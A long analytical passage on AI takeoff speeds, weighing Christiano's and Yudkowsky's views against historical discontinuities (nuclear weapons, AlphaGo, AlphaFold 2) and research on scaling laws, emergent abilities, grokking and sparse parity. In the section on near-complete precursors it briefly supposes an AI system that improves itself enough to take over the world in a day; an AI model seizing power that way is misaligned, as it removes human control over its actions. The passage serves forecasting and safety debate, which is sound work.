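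Someone following aircraft or rockets could have predicted such a jump. Grace says this of the missile, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and a rocket that reached a certain speed would have intercontinental range. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano proposed forecasting AI in the same way, by extrapolating several trends and estimating where they cross. This works only if the new technology is visible and somebody is measuring the right quantity before the trends cross.

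### Nuclear weapons

Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the most extreme exception to his picture of technological progress. Before 1945, explosives had taken about 1,000 years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight in TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend.

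Nuclear weapons apparently did not make explosive power cheaper at first. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,000 in 1920. In 1946, the same explosive power from a nuclear bomb cost about $17,000 counting only the cost of an additional bomb, or $111,000 if the first nine bombs shared the cost of the Manhattan Project, which developed them. A much later American plan implies a cost of about $400.

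These figures are rough. The estimated cost of an additional bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The figure for TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so conventional weapons may have cost considerably more. The evidence is too weak to show whether nuclear or conventional weapons were cheaper in 1946, but it doesn't suggest a jump in cost-effectiveness like the one in power per kilogram.

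AI Impacts points out that some theories of continuous progress predict smooth improvement in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than in power per kilogram, which would make nuclear weapons less of an exception than they seem. But power per kilogram also mattered, because an air force has to carry its explosives to the target. At ten tons a flight, it would take 2,000 flights to deliver what Fat Man delivered in one. The United States was also willing to pay more to have the bomb before the war ended. Neither measure fully captures what the builders wanted, so calling one of them the optimised metric doesn't settle the case.

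#### Why the first bombs were so powerful

In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) attributes the jump to physics. Nuclear fuel typically stores about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical fuel, and no material falls between them. Even a very inefficient nuclear bomb would therefore release far more energy per kilogram than TNT.

A powerful new principle does not always produce a jump. Jet engines could eventually drive cars much faster than piston engines could, but the first jet cars to take the speed record were only slightly faster than their rivals. Grace suggested that nuclear weapons had no similarly weak early version because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A reader objected that engineers can make very weak nuclear devices, including one American weapon with the power of only ten tons of TNT. Another reader replied that engineers would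 have had a reason to start with a weak device only if it had been much easier to build.

The history of spending also fits Christiano's view that neglected fields are more prone to jumps. Physicists began to think nuclear weapons plausible only in about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent $23 billion on them in 2018 dollars. An industry that had made chemical explosives for centuries had invested almost nothing in nuclear ones. But the earlier lack of investment doesn't explain the size of the jump, because on Grace's account a small programme lasting centuries would also have produced no nuclear weapons for a long time and then very powerful ones.

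### Can a near-complete precursor be nearly useless?

Yudkowsky's main objection to *Takeoff speeds* is that a precursor with 95% of a technology need not have even 10% of its impact. He gives several examples in his recorded exchange with Christiano. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower. The first nuclear reactor produced no useful power an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, although it was almost able to sustain one. He knew of no currency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

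The objection is right in principle that an almost complete design can be useless. But Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much of the technology a precursor would contain. He expects earlier systems to *do* practically the same thing, only less well. If an AI system could improve itself enough to take over the world in a day, he would expect another, years earlier, that could have done it in a month. A prototype that can't fly is not a counterexample, because the performance that matters is that of the first working version.

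The first working versions in Yudkowsky's examples were not very useful either. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew hundreds of feet, and no aircraft crossed the Atlantic nonstop until 16 years later. The first reactor initially ran at about half a watt. Bitcoin appeared in 2009 and traded for less than a dollar until 2011. In each case a new ability appeared suddenly, but its practical effects grew over years. Nuclear weapons are different because the first ones could destroy cities.

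Yudkowsky argues that AI could jump as the nuclear bomb did, even if many other inventions do not, and that a history of smooth progress in its components would give no assurance that it won't. His two examples from AI, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, are harder for Christiano to answer because both involve scores that people were already trying to raise.

#### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Two years earlier, Bostrom had written that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the human champion in about a decade. AlphaGo's win came roughly eight years earlier than that estimate.

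In 2021 Christiano used the programs' ratings to make a different estimate. The best programs of 2012 had reached a strong amateur level. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was four or five ranks stronger, which is close to the old rate of one rank a year. Progress then sped up, and by 2017 DeepMind had a successor rated about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which makes the jump 11 years. Some of the gain came from more powerful hardware, and games between versions of the same program can exaggerate differences in strength. Christiano's final estimate of the jump was about ten years.

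Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen the scale in hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable, since the step from strong amateur to top professional seemed enormous to him. Christiano replied that his graph of ranks dated from 2014. Even so, a ten-year jump is substantial for a metric that programmers were directly optimising, though it is far smaller than the jumps in the table of ten events.

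Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to the lack of earlier investment in Go programs. One of the leading programs before AlphaGo was mostly the work of a single programmer, whereas DeepMind assigned a team with a large company's computers. He said that "pull an AlphaGo" describes a large laboratory taking over from individuals. AI Impacts did not measure this case, although Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes it as saying that Go programs, adjusted for hardware, were particularly important to check. It did examine chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and an image-recognition contest that a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. Neither showed a jump equal to ten years of earlier progress, but the contest had only two years of earlier results to compare with.

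#### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Since 1994, research groups have tested such predictions every two years in a contest called CASP, which scores them out of 100 against shapes measured in laboratories. In the hardest category, the best group's median score was roughly 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

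If the score was 40 in 2006 and 59 in 2018, it rose by an average of 1.6 points a year. At that rate, the 28 points gained between 2018 and 2020 would have taken about 17 years, so AlphaFold 2 was about 15 years ahead of trend. Measured against the rapid gain between 2016 and 2018, it was only about a year ahead. On that measure, though, the first AlphaFold was the jump, because the score had hardly improved in the preceding decade. The sizes of these jumps are approximate because the difficulty of the proteins varied between contests.

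AlphaFold 2 is a better example for Yudkowsky than AlphaGo because dozens of academic groups had been competing for more than 20 years on almost exactly the metric that jumped. Yudkowsky attributed the result to DeepMind's unusual skill at combining many existing ideas. Christiano said he did not know how large the field was and guessed that AlphaFold 2's value was fairly small. He is surprised when research spending produces something worth far more than it cost, not whenever a score jumps. Two of AlphaFold 2's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which suggests that his guess was too low for its scientific value, but the prize is weak evidence of its commercial value.

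If Christiano's explanation is that academic groups lacked DeepMind's money, engineers and computers, then smooth progress on a metric requires both many people working on it for a long time and investment roughly equal to what the result is worth. That makes his claim harder to refute with past cases, but gives him a clear reason to expect AI progress to become smoother as spending grows.

### How crowded a field has to be

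In a follow-up discussion the same month, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues considered how far other technologies can guide expectations about AI. Christiano relied on two regularities. Making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and larger potential rewards attract more people to work towards them. He considered the first a strong empirical fact and the second slightly less reliable. Small ideas that have big effects without much further work are therefore rare, and rarest where many people have already searched.

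Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said Christiano's argument also required that, if building a transformative AI costs $100 billion, others must first have spent $10 billion on the same approach and already gained large benefits from it. Yudkowsky thought that a core team often gains little from growing beyond about 50 researchers, so a small group might succeed before large investments are made.

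Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that much could be learned about AI from a catalogue of ships and telescopes. He argued that physics determines what a new device can do, regardless of how impressive earlier inventions were. Someone in 1800 who learned that a bomb using unknown physics would one day destroy cities could not have estimated its full power from the history of boats and buildings. Humans are already an example of general intelligence transforming the world, so he would base a forecast on what is known about minds.

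Shah replied that if large sudden effects are rare in many unrelated fields, there may be a common reason, even if nobody knows it. If one technology in 20 behaved like nuclear weapons, he would start with a probability of about 5% that the next one would too, and revise it as he learned more. Entirely new physics would be a good reason to raise it. He saw no equivalent in AI, because he did not think that human brains work in a fundamentally different way from neural networks. The AI Impacts figures can provide only a rough starting probability because of how the researchers chose their trends.

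It is also hard to say what counts as part of a crowded field. When AlphaGo appeared, companies were spending billions on better software, but very little of that money went to programs that played Go. Yudkowsky expects the decisive AI system to be similar, a strange prototype at the edge of an industry whose total investment looks enormous. Christiano doubts that a technique useful for general problem-solving would stay at the edge for long, because it would also help with work companies already pay for.

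Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if people had spent only $100 billion on AI research in all of history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. Such a surge could produce a jump, much as the Manhattan Project did. His forecast therefore depends on spending growing steadily enough for somebody to try the cheaper versions first.

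## Neural network training: the loss and the skills

Neural network training is a closer test of Christiano's fourth premise than evolution or the history of technology, because the optimised metric is known. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, stochastic gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to lower a single quantity, the pretraining loss. Researchers can record the loss throughout, save copies of the model along the way and test each copy on skills such as arithmetic. They can also repeat the training with one thing changed.

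For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a very large number of tokens.

If the premise is right, the loss should fall smoothly while skills may appear suddenly. Large language models mostly fit this pattern. But in some small networks the loss stalls and then drops sharply. Comparing these networks with large language models suggests that the loss usually falls smoothly less because it is optimised than because it averages over many skills.

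### Scaling laws

The standard formula for the loss of a language model, as given in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), is

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers fit the five constants to the results of small models and use the formula to predict the loss of larger ones. The constant e is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other two terms follow power laws, one in N and one in D, and each shrinks by a fixed percentage every time its variable doubles.

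The loss falls steadily but slowly as models grow. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Pythia, a family of openly available models, the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. Ten times as many parameters therefore lowered the loss by about 17%. The estimate excludes the largest of the seven models, which did not fit the curve.

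A scaling law compares models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. It does not describe how loss has changed across successive commercial models, because that change also depends on improvements to the recipe.

Even with a fixed recipe, the smooth curve takes work to find. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters while varying the hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose in advance, such as the size of each training step. With four combinations of settings at each scale, they saw no scaling law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one, and with 64, a law appeared but predicted larger models poorly. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate law.

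The law thus describes the best model anyone can obtain at each size, much as the frontier in Christiano's argument describes the best products anyone can build. Typical attempts are more erratic, at least with small models. More settings work well for larger models. The share that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

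### Sudden skills and all-or-nothing scores

Skills looked much less orderly than the loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying small numbers, versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same, but only at 68 billion.

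Another example was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

Such patterns could mislead experts. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when shown one example. Its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times as much training computation.

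*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the tasks. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%.

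Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like sudden improvement on the task. If each new model halves the error rate per step, starting from 50%, the share of completed tasks goes from 0.1% to 6%, 26%, 52% and 73%. Someone who tested only the first and fourth models would see a jump from 0.1% to 52%. Such gaps between tested models were common. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, could query GPT-3 models in only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

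"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the apparent jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic came from how it was measured. When the score counted wrong digits instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, performance improved smoothly with model size. The paper also used many more test questions. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100, but should get about ten right out of 10,000. With enough questions, even the small models did better than chance.

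Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in it appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The researchers could also create apparent jumps by changing the scoring rule. Networks that compress and reconstruct images improved smoothly with size, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the researchers counted only images whose error fell below a cut-off.

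Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, they assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of the skills that appeared suddenly involved choosing an option rather than completing several steps. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice questions are also scored as all or nothing. LaMDA's jumps on these questions disappeared when they scored the probabilities it gave to each option.

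They did not claim that language models never gain abilities suddenly, and they acknowledged that the best score depends on what people want. This matters for Christiano's forecast, which is about usefulness. A customer who needs a ten-step calculation to be correct gains little from a model that gets half the steps right, so the sudden curve is the relevant one for that customer. Someone who can check and repair individual steps benefits much earlier. In either case, the smooth score is useful to forecasters because it can show that the model is approaching the steep part of the sudden curve.

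### Abilities that appear below a threshold loss

Scoring rules do not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions after about every 43 billion tokens of training. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

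On eight of the 12 sets, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. A loss of 2.2 means that the geometric average of the probabilities given to the correct next token is about 11%. The exact threshold depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens, so it has no wider significance.

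Du and colleagues also used smoother scores for the two exams. The average probability of the correct answer stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to each option, improved earlier, but only towards 0.75. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can get 0.75 by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. Some of the smooth progress in such scores may therefore come from models becoming less confident in wrong answers before they can identify any right ones.

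This is good evidence that some skills really start late, although the researchers did not report smoother scores for the word problems. It is weaker evidence of jumps, because once the loss passed the threshold, the slope changed and performance climbed gradually. A forecaster extrapolating from the flat part would have missed the skill, but continued testing would have detected it while it was still weak.

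A flat average can also hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. Suppose accuracy on the easy half drops from 50% to 40% while accuracy on the hard half climbs from 20% to 30%, so the average stays at 35%. If both halves then improve, the average suddenly starts to rise, even though accuracy on the hard half had been increasing all along.

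### How often skills follow a predictable curve

The dispute has since moved from particular examples to how many skills researchers can forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell.

Not all of the other 61% jumped. The researchers sorted these 28 tests into several patterns. In some, larger models did worse, or did better and then worse. In others, the results were very noisy or had no trend. Only one pattern, which they called "breakthrough", had the long flat stretch and then steep rise of a sudden skill.

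The pattern also depended on the experiment. A common-sense test produced a smooth curve in one study and an irregular one in another, which offered fewer answer choices. A reading test seemed to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. This unpredictability is partly a measurement problem, and Lourie and colleagues expected that better techniques might reduce it.

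Later work has been more successful, within limits. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and uses it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The predictions were within three percentage points on average. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses substitute measures from the first 80,000 steps of a training run to forecast accuracy at 1.4 million steps, an 18-fold extrapolation.

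But the 2025 predictions used only models that were already at least five points above chance, because results below that level were too erratic. The reason is partly mathematical. Predictable curves for accuracy are usually S-shaped, and *Universal scaling law* (2026) straightens them with a formula that measures how far a model has come from guessing against how far it still has to go:

ℓ = ln[(accuracy − floor) / (1 − accuracy)]

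With four options, the floor is the 25% expected from guessing. On this scale, going from 25.5% to 27% is as large a step as going from 60% to about 84%. A test of ordinary length can't reliably distinguish 25.5% from 27%, so a small measurement error near the floor can greatly change the forecast.

Forecasters can therefore predict the growth of existing skills much better than the arrival of new ones. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on other researchers' finding that models with the same training data and the same loss tend to have the same abilities. This holds even if nobody can tell in advance which abilities a lower loss will bring.

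### Identical training runs with different results

Chance also makes skills hard to forecast. A random seed is a number that fixes the random elements of training, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't see how much the result depends on the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on addition, using 200 random seeds for each network size. The networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40 digits. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some seeds succeeding and others failing almost entirely. As networks grew, the share of successful seeds rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

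Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. The average over many seeds rises by 20 percentage points with each increase in size. A researcher who trains one network of each size might see two failures followed by three complete successes, and conclude that the skill became possible at the third size.

However, success appeared abruptly at three layers. Networks with fewer layers almost never succeeded, while a cluster of three-layer networks did. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum size the skill requires, which can be well below the size at which most networks acquire it.

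They found the same clusters in a real language model. They made 80 copies of the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, replaced part of each copy's top layer with different random numbers, and continued training the copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% on MMLU and another scored 25% or more. Copies of a model three times as large all scored about as well as guessing or better.

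Since guessing gives 25%, the groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer in the right format, a much less impressive skill than knowledge of law or history. But the clusters remained when the researchers measured the loss on the answers, so the scoring rules did not create them. The loss on ordinary training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 copies. Copies that were almost indistinguishable on the optimised metric therefore differed sharply in a by-product capability, as Christiano's premise allows.

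Baherwani, Chen and colleagues found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) that luck also affects when a skill appears during training. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and had to continue it. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned earlier on average.

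In the runs examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies of the model, typically 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. The models' attention changed at the same time. Attention is the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier tokens to predict the next one, and it consists of many parallel units called heads. To continue the sequence, some heads had to learn to attend to the previous token, and others to find where the current number had appeared before.

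The researchers tested whether attention was the obstacle by taking the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy that had the skill and imposing them on the copy saved just before. The earlier copy could then do most of the task. It already had everything else it needed, so adding the last part made the whole skill appear, much as a single mutation completed EQU in the digital organisms. Each test used only one question, and the models were tiny by current standards, so the study does not show that broad skills such as programming arrive in the same way.

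### Grokking: a by-product that arrives late

Small networks trained on artificial problems are easier to study because researchers know exactly what the network has to learn. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks of about 400,000 parameters on tables of simple operations. One was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do after 12. They trained the network on half of the equations in the table, with every number replaced by an abstract symbol, and tested whether it could complete the rest.

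A neural network got nearly all of its training equations right within 1,000 steps, but did hardly better than chance on unseen equations until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on the unseen equations then rose to nearly 100% by about step 1,000,000. The researchers called this delayed success "grokking". The network apparently memorised the answers first and only much later found a rule that worked for new cases.

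Grokking fits Christiano's premise well. Training directly improved accuracy on the training equations, and this accuracy quickly became almost perfect. The ability to solve new equations was a by-product that improved long afterwards, when training accuracy could barely rise any further. Training accuracy alone would have given no reason to expect that improvement.

The published graph is better evidence of a delay than of a sudden leap. The late rise looks steep because training steps are plotted on a logarithmic scale, but it lasted from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000, about nine-tenths of the run.

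The delay also depended on the amount of data. It typically occurred when the network had barely enough examples to find the rule. With more examples, performance on the training equations and new ones improved at closer to the same time. For one operation, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the delay by 40% to 50%. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required a slightly unusual set-up. Du and colleagues point out that large language models are generally trained on too much text to memorise all of it, although they might memorise particular patterns and grok them later.

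### Sparse parity: an optimised loss that stalls and drops

Christiano's premise fares much worse on a problem called sparse parity. The network receives a string of, say, 50 binary digits and has to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits is even or odd, without being told which three. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and identifying two of the right digits doesn't help predict the answer, because the third is equally likely to make it even or odd.

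In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on such problems. The loss typically stayed almost flat for a long time, then fell rapidly as the network solved the problem. Training directly optimised this loss. Every step used fresh examples, so the delay was not due to memorisation, unlike in grokking. They also proved that an idealised network has an error rate of at least 49% for almost all of the time before it reaches a perfect solution, where guessing gives 50%. If the number of relevant digits is fixed at three or more, the share of time with visible progress shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer.

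Based on the mathematics, the network appears to progress gradually before its answers improve. At the start of training, the slope of the loss is slightly different for the digits that matter than for the others. Each step adds a little to the parameters connected to those digits, until these parameters are large enough to affect the answers. A lucky blind search is a less likely explanation, because blind searches sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of the million runs in one experiment did.

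The researchers observed this by measuring the largest change in any parameter from its starting value. This measure rose steadily while the loss appeared flat. Sparse parity therefore reverses the pattern that Christiano describes, because the optimised metric changed suddenly while a quantity that nobody was optimising changed smoothly.

The loss must have been falling very slightly during the plateau, or there would have been no slope to follow. The case is therefore consistent with a strictly mathematical version of the premise, in which "continuously" only means without a break. But it refutes the version that matters for forecasting, since the recent trend in the loss gave almost no sign of the coming change.

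Unlike the drifting RNA molecules, the network was getting closer to a solution all the time, and the right measurement could have shown this before the error fell. Finding that measurement required a good understanding of the problem, which people seldom have for the skills of large models. The plateau also depended on the network's design. In two of the designs, the error on the same problem began to fall immediately and in a straight line.

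### The quantisation model: many sudden skills and a smooth loss

The loss of a large language model falls smoothly, even though a network can learn a single skill abruptly. To explain this, Michaud and colleagues proposed that what a model learns comes in many indivisible pieces, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a method of adding numbers, and a model either has it or lacks it. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and the model learns the most frequently useful ones first.

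Suppose the *k*th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), and each missing skill adds the same loss to the tokens that need it. After a model has learned the first *n* skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. If larger models learn proportionally more skills, this loss follows a power law in the number of parameters.

For example, if α = 1, the most common skill is needed for 61% of tokens, the second most common for 15%, the third for 7%, and so on. Suppose a missing skill adds 1 to the loss on each token that needs it, and a learned skill adds nothing.

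| Skills learned | Remaining loss | Fall in loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

Every skill goes from absent to complete in a single step. The first few skills cause large drops in the loss, but by the hundredth, each one removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, so the curve looks smooth. For a language model, the individual drops would be much smaller with an exponent closer to the 0.083 measured on Pythia.

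Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by combining 500 sparse parity problems in one dataset. Part of each input specified which problem to solve, and some problems came up much more often than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, roughly as the model predicts.

The theory also has mathematical support. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that one kind of two-layer network learns each part of its task abruptly, but that many of these transitions at different times add up to a smooth scaling law.

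It is less certain that real language models work this way. Michaud and colleagues found that in Pythia, the loss on some individual tokens improved abruptly at a particular model size, but the loss on most improved at several sizes. They suggested that predicting most tokens draws on many quanta at once. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a skill that improves gradually would look much the same. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts the effect of more parameters well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps.

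In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) give more direct evidence that smooth losses conceal sudden changes. They developed a method for finding groups of examples whose loss changes in similar ways during training. In both arithmetic and English text, they found breakthroughs on particular groups that did not show up in the overall loss. They argue that such breakthroughs happen frequently throughout training.

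### Averaging and optimisation

The two parity experiments come close to a controlled comparison. In both, gradient descent optimised the loss directly. With a single problem the loss stalled and then dropped, and with 500 it fell smoothly. The number of separate problems can explain this difference, but optimisation can't by itself, since it was present in both cases.

Optimisation still makes the loss go down in the first place, and careful tuning keeps poorly trained models from obscuring the trend. It also affects the order in which a network learns skills. If training in the sketch acquired skills in a random order, the loss would fall by 0.61 when it learned the most common one, perhaps after hundreds of rarer skills. Training tends to find the most common skills first, so the largest drops come early, as the largest gains on glucose did in Lenski's bacteria.

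Averaging smooths the loss only if the skills are learned separately. If one discovery gave a model with 100 skills another 900, the loss in the sketch would fall by 90% at once. Something similar happens on a small scale in real training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) recounts that language models suddenly become better at using earlier text when they form attention heads that copy earlier patterns. In another case, a language model learned to attend to grammatical structure during a brief drop in the loss. A mechanism that many predictions share can therefore visibly change the average. Yudkowsky's view requires a mechanism that does this for a much wider range of abilities, and late in development instead of early. The smoothness of scaling laws so far is some evidence that such mechanisms are rare within a fixed recipe, but little evidence about a new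 recipe.

If the loss were smooth because of optimisation, Christiano could infer that AI's usefulness would also grow smoothly once developers optimised for it. But if averaging is the main cause, usefulness will grow smoothly only to the extent that it is spread over many skills that arrive at different times. The loss weights each skill by how often it helps to predict text, whereas customers weight it by what it is worth to them. In the sketch, the 101st skill matters for about one token in 17,000, so learning it barely moves the loss. But if it were the last skill a model needed to do a whole job without supervision, it could account for a large share of the model's value.

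## What AI developers optimise for, and abilities they overlook

Christiano expects AI's usefulness to grow smoothly because people build AI to be useful. But several kinds of selection shape AI systems. The training algorithm optimises a single number, such as the pretraining loss. Laboratories compare designs and finished models, largely by test scores, and build on the best. Customers decide which models are worth paying for.

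Christiano's argument depends on selection by laboratories and the market, since he grants that selection shifts suddenly within single training runs. But a sudden gain within a run still reaches customers when the laboratory releases the model. If laboratories release many models of gradually increasing size, customers will probably see a weak version of most abilities first. If each model instead uses 100 times as much computing power as the last, customers get every ability that appears in that range on the same day.

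### Whether researchers will find every simple improvement

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo's second question is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, and he put the chance at 30%. He gave 50% for his first question, about simple changes to animals. If the two are independent, the chance that both claims hold is 15%. A reader asked why, given that low chance, Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo replied that each further layer of argument made him less confident that the argument was about the right thing.

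Ngo's main example of a neglected idea is the neural network. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple neural networks, and the field largely dismissed the approach. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could bring chimpanzees huge gains in fitness. AI researchers have humans as an example to copy, but he noted that this had not taught them much about how intelligence works.

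The history of neural networks supports Ngo's claim about neglect, but not his claim about its consequences. Large networks would have been impractical on the computers of 1969 anyway, and AlexNet's success in 2012 was not a clear jump by AI Impacts' measure.

Ngo gave two reasons why AI might be more prone to such oversights than other technologies. First, engineers understand the parts of a bridge or an engine, but a training algorithm sets the details of a neural network, and researchers understand little about what those details do. Researchers' broad ideas are therefore a poor guide to how to improve the network. Second, researchers may know which ability they want but be unable to train for it, because they can't give good enough feedback or build a suitable environment. Ngo called this "capabilities misspecification". If developers respond by training on whatever is easy to measure,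 they could repeat evolution's mistakes for some of the same reasons.

Shah replied, as he had about monkeys and culture, that what is being selected for matters more than how clever the selector is. A laboratory with a slightly more useful model can sell it. He said he would find Ngo's view much more believable if Ngo could show that people were not selecting AI systems for intelligence.

This is a good answer to the worry that developers will ignore a useful ability when they see it, but a weaker one to the worry about missing ideas, because selection can only act on systems that somebody has built. It also assumes developers can recognise usefulness, which Ngo questioned as well.

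### Why a late idea can produce a larger jump

A missed idea matters more if computing power keeps growing before anyone finds it. Ngo distinguished two cases. If ideas and computing power are substitutes, more of one makes the other less important, and steady growth in computing power smooths out irregular progress in ideas. If they are complements, an idea is worth more when there is more computing power to use it with.

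Suppose computing power starts at 1 unit and quadruples every year. One idea is a pure substitute for computing power, equivalent to a fixed 1 unit whenever researchers find it. Another always doubles the effect of the computing power they have, which equals six months of growth. A third also doubles that effect in year 0, but its multiplier doubles every two years as computing power grows.

| Year of discovery | Computing power | Jump from a fixed gain | Jump from a constant multiplier | Jump from a growing multiplier |
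|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months (2-fold) |
| 4 | 256 | 1 day | 6 months | 1.5 years (8-fold) |
| 8 | 65,536 | 6 minutes | 6 months | 2.5 years (32-fold) |

If researchers find the idea with the growing multiplier in year 0, they still reach the same level in year 8, but through a jump equal to six months of progress followed by faster growth, at about 5.7-fold a year, up from 4-fold. When they find the idea later, most of the gain from that faster growth comes as a jump instead.

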